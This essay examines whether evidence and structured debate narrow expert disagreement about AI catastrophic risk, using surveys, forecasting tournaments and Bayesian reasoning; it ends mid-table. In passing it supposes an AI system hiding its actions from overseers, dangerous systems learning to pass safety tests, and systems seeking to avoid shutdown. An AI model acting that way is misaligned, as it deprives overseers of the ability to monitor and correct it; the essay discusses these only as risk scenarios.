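# Whether More Evidence and Time Narrow Expert Disagreement About Catastrophic Risk from AI

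## What the experts disagree about and how narrowing is measured

People who build, study and forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about the chance that it will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Many of them call their estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists some of the better-known values. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, has said 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, thinks any figure is a wild guess but calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Whether argument, evidence and time can narrow this disagreement depends partly on what each person is estimating and partly on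 what counts as narrowing.

### The camps and the outcomes

The usual names for the two camps, "concerned" and "skeptical", come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It reports an "adversarial collaboration" among 22 people, a project in which opponents work together to locate the source of their dispute. The concerned participants, all specialists in AI or in another risk, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptical participants gave 0.12%. Most of them were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on questions that resolve within a year or two. In wider use, the concerned are those who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at roughly 10% or more, and the skeptical are those who put it near or below 1%. These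 names are milder than "doomer" and "accelerationist", labels used in an online debate that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes as beginning to turn tribal.

The organizers picked those 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how many experts hold views at either extreme. A broad survey is better for that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The median answer to its general question on extinction was 5%, which falls between the camps. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. But a researcher who answers 5% doesn't necessarily spend much time worrying about it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 researchers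 an open question about what worried them most, and concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threat was not their main concern.

The outcomes differ from study to study, and the differences matter. Forecasting researchers usually define a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. Extinction is a much narrower event. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which also covers a world where people live on without power over their future. One version of their question named human inability to control AI as the cause. That describes only some of the ways in which AI could bring about the outcome, so it should get the lower probability, yet the median rose to 10%. (Different respondents saw each version.)

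The gap between two groups also depends on which outcome they rate. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, gave an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He described a 2022 tournament that, by Hadshar's count, included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts' estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', but their estimate for a catastrophe was only about twice as high.

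The period a forecast covers matters as much. According to Karger, the two groups in the adversarial collaboration began at 25% and 0.1% for the period to 2100. For the next 1,000 years they gave 40% and 30%, but for a wider set of bad outcomes that included an AI-caused halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Because the period and the set of outcomes both changed, we can't tell from these figures how much of the agreement comes from the longer period alone. They do show that a person can be skeptical about catastrophe this century and still see a serious risk in the longer term. Public statements often leave out the date. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% without giving a deadline, whereas Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic quoted by Harford (2026) in *The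 problem with P(doom)*, gives more than 10% "within the next decade".

### Speed, danger and policy

Arguments about AI risk tend to conflate how fast AI will advance, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and what people should do about it. Experts who agree on one of these questions may still disagree on the others.

The adversarial collaboration gives the clearest case. Its organizers defined powerful AI as systems that outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptical group gave a 90% chance that such systems would exist by 2100 and the concerned group gave 88%, but their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of 250. Karger acknowledges that the two groups may have pictured different things under the same definition. Researchers still disagree about how fast AI will advance over shorter periods. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and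 Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes them as divided over whether and when AI systems will improve their own successors in a self-reinforcing loop. Even so, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could accept the faster timetable without changing that estimate.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, into their premises. On existential risk, the two sides differed over forecasts and causes, and seldom over present facts. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI will spread too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of a superhuman system would require enormously complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that an existential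 failure allows no second attempt. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so their dispute is not over values. The study covers only what guests chose to say on one podcast, and in 76% of the arguments the models had to supply at least one unstated premise. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that evidence could help narrow the disagreement, since forecasts can be checked as time passes, though a causal claim about whether people could recover from a failure is harder to test before one happens.

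Experts can agree on policy while disagreeing about the probability of catastrophe, or the reverse. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute although he was less worried about extinction than its founder. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he does not know how worried to be, but that the stakes are very high because lowering the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed without having to state a probability, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

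People with similar risk estimates can also want opposite things. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, compared respondents' estimates of the risk of an AI-induced catastrophe with the level of risk at which they would still push for continued US leadership in AI. For 61%, the estimate was at or above that level. Two respondents could both estimate the risk at 5% and disagree about whether 5% is tolerable. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but 35% preferred slower AI progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers can form such a majority even if their risk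 estimates remain far apart.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard account of how evidence should change a probability is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a test catches an AI system hiding its actions from its overseers, and two people both judge this three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The concerned person, who starts at 20%, goes from odds of 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. The skeptical person, who starts at 0.1%, goes from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%. Both gave the evidence the same weight, but the first moved 23 percentage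 points and the second only 0.2, so an onlooker could easily mistake the second person for stubborn.

Moving someone from 0.1% to 20% requires a likelihood ratio of about 250. Several independent findings can together supply that ratio, because their individual ratios multiply. Five findings with a ratio of three each come to 243, enough to move the skeptic to 19.6%. Independence is a demanding condition, however, and five reports of the same behavior in closely related models would fall well short of it. Five independent findings of that strength would also move the concerned person from 20% to 98%. Each finding multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so the concerned person's odds stay about 250 times the skeptic's. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds gap, shrinks only when the two people assign different strengths to the evidence they have seen.

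### Three measures of a gap

Suppose next that after some years the concerned person has gone from 20% to 25% and the skeptic from 0.1% to 1%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 20% | 25% |
| Skeptical person | 0.1% | 1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 24 |
| Ratio of the probabilities | 200 | 25 |
| Ratio of the odds | 250 | 33 |

The two have drifted apart in percentage points but come much closer when measured by the ratio of their probabilities or of their odds. The skeptic has made by far the larger move, equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten, compared with one and a third for the concerned person. The gap in percentage points barely reflects the skeptic's move, and would barely reflect a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% either.

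Good news would produce the opposite pattern. If both people see evidence three times likelier in a safe world, the concerned person drops to 7.7% and the skeptic to 0.03%. The gap in percentage points shrinks from about 20 to under 8, while the ratio of probabilities rises from 200 to about 230. A run of quiet years could therefore look like growing agreement when measured in percentage points, even though the two had always agreed on what those years meant and the ratio of their odds had not changed. The gap in points may be what matters to a policymaker weighing expected losses, but the odds are the better guide to whether evidence is changing minds.

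Both measures compare two people, or the midpoints of two groups. A third measure, the interquartile range, describes the spread within one group as the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the ranking and the answer three quarters of the way up. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer to the general extinction question was 5% and the interquartile range was 19 points, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less and at least a quarter answered 19% or more. A median can stay the same for years while the spread around it widens or narrows, and two groups' medians can converge while each group remains divided. A larger sample can also give a false impression of consensus. When Grace and colleagues plotted forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task, the confidence interval around the average was narrower than a year earlier. They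 warn that the interval narrowed because there were more respondents, and that individual predictions had not converged.

### Whether a single probability means anything

All of these measures rely on the stated numbers, but some of the people who give such numbers don't take them seriously. Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. Harford points out that the usual method of defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting works badly when the event is human extinction. Experimental evidence also supports the doubt. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. Giving examples of other low-probability events sharply lowered the estimates. AI researchers have more quantitative training and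 may be less easily swayed, but the difference between 3% and 6% still deserves little weight.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the objection a mathematical form. If a die has a star on one face, nothing on two others, and three faces hidden, the visible faces suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But only one face in six definitely has a star, and as many as four in six might. Lohn calls the one in six the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and the four in six its Plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance, which is small for a well-studied hazard. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in the case of AI catastrophe and that a single probability hides it.

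To make ignorance explicit, Lohn splits an opinion into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to one. The probability of catastrophe is C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The 250-fold gap can therefore arise between people who are equally certain that catastrophe will happen. A skeptic with C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5 has a probability of 0.1%. A concerned person with C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998 has a probability of 25%. They differ in how certain they are that catastrophe will not happen and in how much they know. If news moved 0.01 from I to N for each of them, the concerned person's probability would fall from 25% to about 4%, while the skeptic's would barely change.

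Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, since nobody had asked the participants for these quantities, and doubts that it fits them. The reasons they gave suggest that the concerned participants did see more evidence for catastrophe and the skeptical participants more against it. The method's different rules for combining experts' judgments also give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

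Karger defends plain probabilities on practical grounds. People who debate AI policy already rely on some estimate of the risk, usually without stating it, and their differences are harder to discuss without a reference set of numbers. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s for much the same reason. Two people who both speak of "a serious risk" may have 1% and 50% in mind, and no one could tell afterwards whether they had moved closer. The sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for comparisons between studies than for repeated questions to the same people, because a steady bias in the answers distorts measured change less. Lohn would also keep the probability question, but would add two more about the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe. As of May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to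 AI risk.

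## When shared evidence should produce agreement

Bayes' rule determines how much one person should change an estimate after seeing a piece of evidence. Two theorems extend it to pairs of people and give conditions under which they should reach the same estimate. Some of those conditions fail for AI risk, so the two camps could keep disagreeing without either reasoning badly.

### Two theorems about agreement

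David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the older theorem in 1962. They considered two people who start with different opinions and watch the same stream of observations. If neither rules out an event that the other thinks is possible, both can be certain that their probabilities for all future events will eventually become close and stay close. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the result by saying that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data.

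Agreement can require a lot of evidence. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads on 11% of tosses and the other on 89%. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some event over the longer future still differ by 23 points. It also matters whether both people consider the same events possible. If one is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain of 70%, no number of tosses will change either person's mind.

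Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors (the probabilities they held before learning anything) and their present estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have learned different things in private. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

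The proof starts with the set of possibilities consistent with what the two people know in common. One person's private information divides that set into smaller parts, and because this person's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every part. The event's probability over the whole set therefore equals that estimate. The same reasoning applies to the other person, and because their priors are equal, the event has only one probability over the whole set, so the two estimates must be equal.

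Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. The other sees tails and puts it at one third. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other made, because three heads in four tosses also gives two thirds. They then have to keep exchanging revised estimates until the figures match. Two experts who exchange only their probabilities of an AI catastrophe are in a similar position, because "5%" doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

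Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as a card version of another of Aumann's examples shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, and Bob learns only whether it is card 4. If the card is 1, Ann's estimate is one half and Bob's is one third, and each can deduce the other's. They still differ because Bob can't exclude card 3, and if the card were 3, Ann would not know his estimate. Once Bob says "one third" aloud, he knows that Ann has ruled out card 4. Her estimate would now drop to zero if the card were 3, so when she repeats "one half", Bob can exclude card 3 and raises his estimate to one half.

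### Which assumptions fail for AI risk

The condition about possible events mostly holds. Even Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves some room for survival, and the skeptics' 0.12% leaves some room for catastrophe.

Aumann had doubts from the start about the assumption of common priors. It follows from a view he credits to the economist John Harsanyi, that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann remarks that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily. People may also give each other's estimates less weight because they suspect systematic bias. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* describes some people as starting with a high probability of AI risk and asking what evidence would lower it, while others start with a low one and wait for an argument to raise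 it. The essay adds that it is unclear how anyone should choose a prior here, or even exactly what a prior would be. People who differ in this way could share everything they know and still disagree.

The long run of data is also missing. Blackwell and Dubins let their observers watch as many events as they like, but nobody can watch many civilizations build advanced AI and count how many end in disaster. A good model can sometimes replace such data. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes an example from Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He can because he knows the suspect is searching six busts for one hidden jewel and can predict everything else the man will do. The two camps share no comparable model of AI development.

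The remaining assumption is that both people interpret each observation in the same way. Even if the camps did interpret evidence the same way, their probability estimates could stay far apart for a long time.

### When both sides agree on the strength of the evidence

On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule becomes addition, so two people who accept the same likelihood ratio move by the same amount and the gap between their log-odds does not change. The gap between their percentages can change a lot, as the figures below show for starting points of 20% and 0.1%.

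| Likelihood ratio | Concerned person | Skeptical person | Gap in points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 250 |
| 3 | 42.9% | 0.3% | 42.6 | 250 |
| 100 | 96.2% | 9.1% | 87.1 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 90.9% | 9.0 | 250 |

As alarming evidence gets stronger, the gap between the two people's estimates first widens and then narrows. It peaks at about 88 percentage points, when the evidence is about 63 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not, and returns to its original size only at a ratio of about 4,000. At a ratio of 100, which would be very strong evidence by most standards, one person is nearly sure of catastrophe and the other still thinks it unlikely. Equally strong reassuring evidence would take their estimates to 0.25% and 0.001%, a difference few people would call a dispute.

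The constant gap in odds is compatible with the Blackwell and Dubins theorem, which concerns the difference between probabilities. Overwhelming evidence moves both people's probabilities close to 0% or close to 100%, where odds that differ 250-fold correspond to nearly the same percentage. If the evidence is weaker, the original disagreement remains.

The log-odds gap can close only if something affects the two people differently. The simplest case is evidence that is new to only one of them. If the concerned person has already allowed for an argument that the skeptic has never heard, hearing it moves only the skeptic. Aumann's exchange of estimates can remove this kind of difference. Once both have absorbed the same material, any remaining gap comes from their priors or from how they interpret the evidence.

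### A test of unknown reliability

Suppose the two people are unsure what the evidence means. Someone runs a test on a long series of AI systems, and each run ends in a warning or a pass. If the test works, it gives warnings on 70% of runs in a world heading for catastrophe and on 30% in a safe one. If it misleads, the two rates swap, perhaps because dangerous systems have learned how to pass. Both people think there is a 90% chance that the test works.

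If both people were certain that the test worked, 30 runs would nearly settle the question. A result of 21 warnings and 9 passes would be about 26,000 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one, which would raise the skeptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 96%. But with the 10% doubt, a warning rate of 70% could mean either that the world is heading for catastrophe and the test works, or that the world is safe and the test misleads. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and more runs can't raise it. The concerned person's probability levels off at 69% and the skeptic's at 0.9%. By then both expect warnings on 70% of future runs, so their predictions of the test results have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would, but they still disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

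This example adapts one from *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006). The general result concerns two people who interpret the signals alike, start from different priors, and give at least some probability to every possible rate of warnings. These two people will still disagree after infinitely many observations, and they can know this in advance. The economists compare this to the argument over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, where agreeing on how often reports of weapons would appear did not help settle whether they existed. If the two people also differ over how likely the test is to mislead, seeing the same results can increase their disagreement.

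Agreement returns if both are certain that warnings will outnumber passes in the dangerous world and passes will outnumber warnings in the safe one, even if they don't know by how much. They could reasonably doubt even this, because more warnings don't always indicate more danger. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear program. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a program, and at three sites it looks conclusive. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, the likelier explanation is that their instruments are wrong.

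The 2016 paper proves that even a tiny doubt about the test can leave a large disagreement. In one example, two people are each almost sure that the test will produce warnings at a particular rate, and the rates they expect differ slightly. Each would treat most other rates as a sign that the test is uninformative. So each expects to learn the truth from the results but expects the other to dismiss them. If their priors are one third and two thirds, their final estimates stay about a third or more apart, however small the doubt becomes.

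Acemoglu and colleagues also found limits to this result. Small doubts cause little lasting disagreement if people regard large surprises as vanishingly rare compared with moderate ones, as under a normal distribution. Disagreement persists under distributions with fatter tails, which often arise when people are unsure of their model. Opinions can also stay close for a long time before they diverge, but only if uncertainty about the signals is small. That condition is hard to meet for tests of how future AI systems will behave.

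### What people can expect of their own estimates

Someone who knew that next year's evidence would raise their estimate should raise it today. More exactly, the average of all the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the present estimate. LessWrong's *Conservation of expected evidence* derives this from a single observation E that may or may not occur. The expected later probability of a hypothesis H is

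P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

This sum is P(H), the present estimate, split into two cases. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) derives the same equation from the idea that thinking about possible future data adds no information and so should not change probabilities.

The direction of the next update can still be predictable. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". This person would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so their current estimate is 42%. That estimate is four times as likely to rise as to fall, but it would rise by 8 points or fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

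The rule also limits how often large moves can occur. If someone at 0.1% gave a 20% chance to later holding 1% or more, their expected later estimate would be at least 0.2%, double their current one. They can give it at most a 10% chance, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%, and even this requires their estimate to end at zero in every other case. The limit covers *ever* reaching 1%, even if the estimate later falls, because the person could plan to stop looking on first reaching 1%, and their expected estimate must still be 0.1% under that plan. Carlsmith gives the general form, which is that nobody should see more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will grow *x*-fold. For someone at 0.1%, the chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20% is therefore at most 0.5%. The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, so Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, can give at most a 1% chance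 to ever falling to 99%.

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% can consistently believe there is up to an 81% chance that their estimate will one day fall to 1%, with the estimate rising to near certainty otherwise. A concerned person can therefore think it likely that they will end up close to the skeptics, but a skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently think it likely that they will end up near 20%.

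A low estimate leaves less room for movement. A forum exchange, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, considers an estimate that moves in steps of one percentage point until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes an average of 1,600 steps from 20%, but only 99 from 1%. Some participants objected that real evidence comes in bursts. For example, a person who expects no sign of catastrophe before it strikes would only lower their estimate slightly with each quiet week. Bursts change the number and size of the steps, but we should still expect less total movement from a lower starting point.

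A skeptic who expects their view to change little may simply be consistent. Bullock examined formal models of Bayesian learning and concluded that political partisans can learn without coming to agree, and that their continued disagreement is never clear evidence of bias. A better check is to ask what would change someone's view and how likely they think it is. Carlsmith describes a skeptic who puts the risk below 0.1% because the argument for catastrophe has not appeared in a journal such as *Nature*. If such a paper would raise this person's estimate above 1%, and they see a 10% chance of one appearing, their present estimate is too low. Carlsmith found a similar problem in a report he had written. He had given a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. On reflection, he expected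 to be more frightened than that once the systems existed.

People can, however, expect *other* people's estimates to move. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) proves that, under fairly standard conditions, each of two people with different priors expects more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own. Suppose our two people see the result of a test that both know to be right nine times in ten. A warning would raise the concerned person's estimate from 20% to 69% and the skeptic's from 0.1% to 0.9%, while a pass would lower them to 2.7% and 0.01%. The concerned person sees a 26% chance of a warning, and so expects the skeptic's estimate to rise to 0.24% on average. The skeptic sees a 10% chance, and so expects the concerned person's estimate to fall to about 9% on average. Whichever result arrives, their odds will still differ by a factor of 250.

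## What months of structured argument changed

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began paying experts and superforecasters to debate threats to human survival. The following spring it brought together a smaller group to argue only about AI. Participants had months to read, write and debate, and in the first project they could earn money by being persuasive. The camps' estimates barely converged, which suggests that good arguments were not enough to bring them together, and some of the movement had causes outside the debate.

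### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as Hadshar did. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to refine them and their written reasons.

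Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy. For the long-run questions, the organizers therefore rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring, and gave bonuses for persuasive reasoning. This gives people a motive to study opposing views closely, but a forecaster who thinks everyone else is wrong earns more by predicting their wrong answers than by trying to correct them.

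The medians below combine figures from Rosenberg and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts in the first two rows are the AI specialists, and those in the last two specialize in any of the risks.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
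| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably comes from a general outlook on catastrophe.

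Several participants thought the format was poorly suited to persuasion. In comments under the institute's announcement, one recalled being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details of the original forecast were hard to remember. Another had often changed views in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more receptive to arguments about extinction. Nobody tested this, but such high dropout makes the experts' medians hard to generalize. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

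Some people also complained about who had taken part. Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

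A strong record on short-term questions does not by itself lead forecasters to a low estimate of AI risk. A commenter on the announcement noted that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who had done very well in Alexander's annual contests, gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster, as did the forecasting site Metaculus. The commenter conceded that this was a tiny sample, confounded by which forecasters Alexander had noticed. Another forum user, replying to the summary of the tournament's AI forecasts, thought the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters was too large to explain away but hard to measure, because the two groups had answered different questions. This user guessed that Samotsvety had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology.

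Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the stalemate. They argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians sifting through clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

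The overestimate is a factual mistake, and it suggests that some concerned participants had a poor understanding of what others believed. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence, because anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would make them too. The stalemate itself doesn't show bias, since Bayesians with different priors can share every argument and still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions.

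### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute designed the adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 partly to answer these complaints. For the skeptical side, it chose 11 tournament participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and argued their case well. For the concerned side, it wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

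Before the debate, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most of them also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They were asked to summarize each other's views and then look for questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators joined about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the online forum when an exchange turned combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

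Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years counted.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptical range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

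The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The ratio of their odds fell from about 330 to 210, narrowing the gap in log-odds by only 8%. Even this may overstate how much the skeptics moved. Their median rose but their mean fell, and in a group of 11 the median is one person's answer. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and another corrected a typing error.

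Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. One of these three had dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that stopped short of it, and one gave no reason. All 22 people took part in the discussions, so there was no comparison group to show how estimates would have changed over those eight weeks without them.

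The strict definition explains only part of the gap. The skeptics did think mass death more likely than a permanent end to civilization, but when the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of the world's people within five years, the median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Risk Analysis*, extends the result to a second study. Both studies paired AI experts with expert forecasters and encouraged them to take each other's perspective and share their best arguments, but neither group changed its long-term risk estimates. The second study makes it less likely that the failure to converge was a one-off. It doesn't show that the result would hold for other kinds of experts, and the paper calls for research on that question.

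### Engagement and understanding

Lack of engagement is now a weak explanation for the disagreement, at least on the skeptics' side. The median skeptic worked for the equivalent of two full weeks and heard the case for concern from people its supporters had recommended. The concerned participants spent less than half as long and had less assigned reading, so the project tested more thoroughly whether skeptics can be persuaded than whether concerned people can.

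Misunderstanding is harder to rule out as a cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers. The concerned participants could state the skeptics' main points: extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics could explain that nobody knows how to align AI systems (make them reliably pursue what people want) and that competition gives developers a reason to be careless. They also understood instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down.

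Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. That seems about right, since being able to list an argument is fairly weak evidence of understanding it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first point, that survival also requires many things to go right. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them or got its facts wrong. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

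The institute's recruitment of participants also limits these findings. Open Philanthropy's staff may have recommended people whose arguments they already found convincing, so the concerned group can't be taken to represent AI experts in general. But having sympathetic people choose the advocates helps test whether a strong version of the case for concern persuades skeptics. The project was a weaker test of whether skeptics could persuade the concerned group, because only two of the skeptics were domain experts. A concerned AI researcher might easily discount a skeptical generalist on technical questions, and the project did not show what would happen if the skeptics were mostly machine learning researchers with views like LeCun's.

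### Different expectations about the future

Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain much of the disagreement between the two groups. If they did, the groups' risk estimates should have come together when participants imagined that a particular development had happened, but the estimates stayed apart. Learning the answer to the best question the participants found about events before 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. The organizers didn't ask how people would react to several developments at once, which might matter more than any one of them.

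Expectations about the longer term explain much more of the disagreement. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of these outcomes will occur. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period.

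| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
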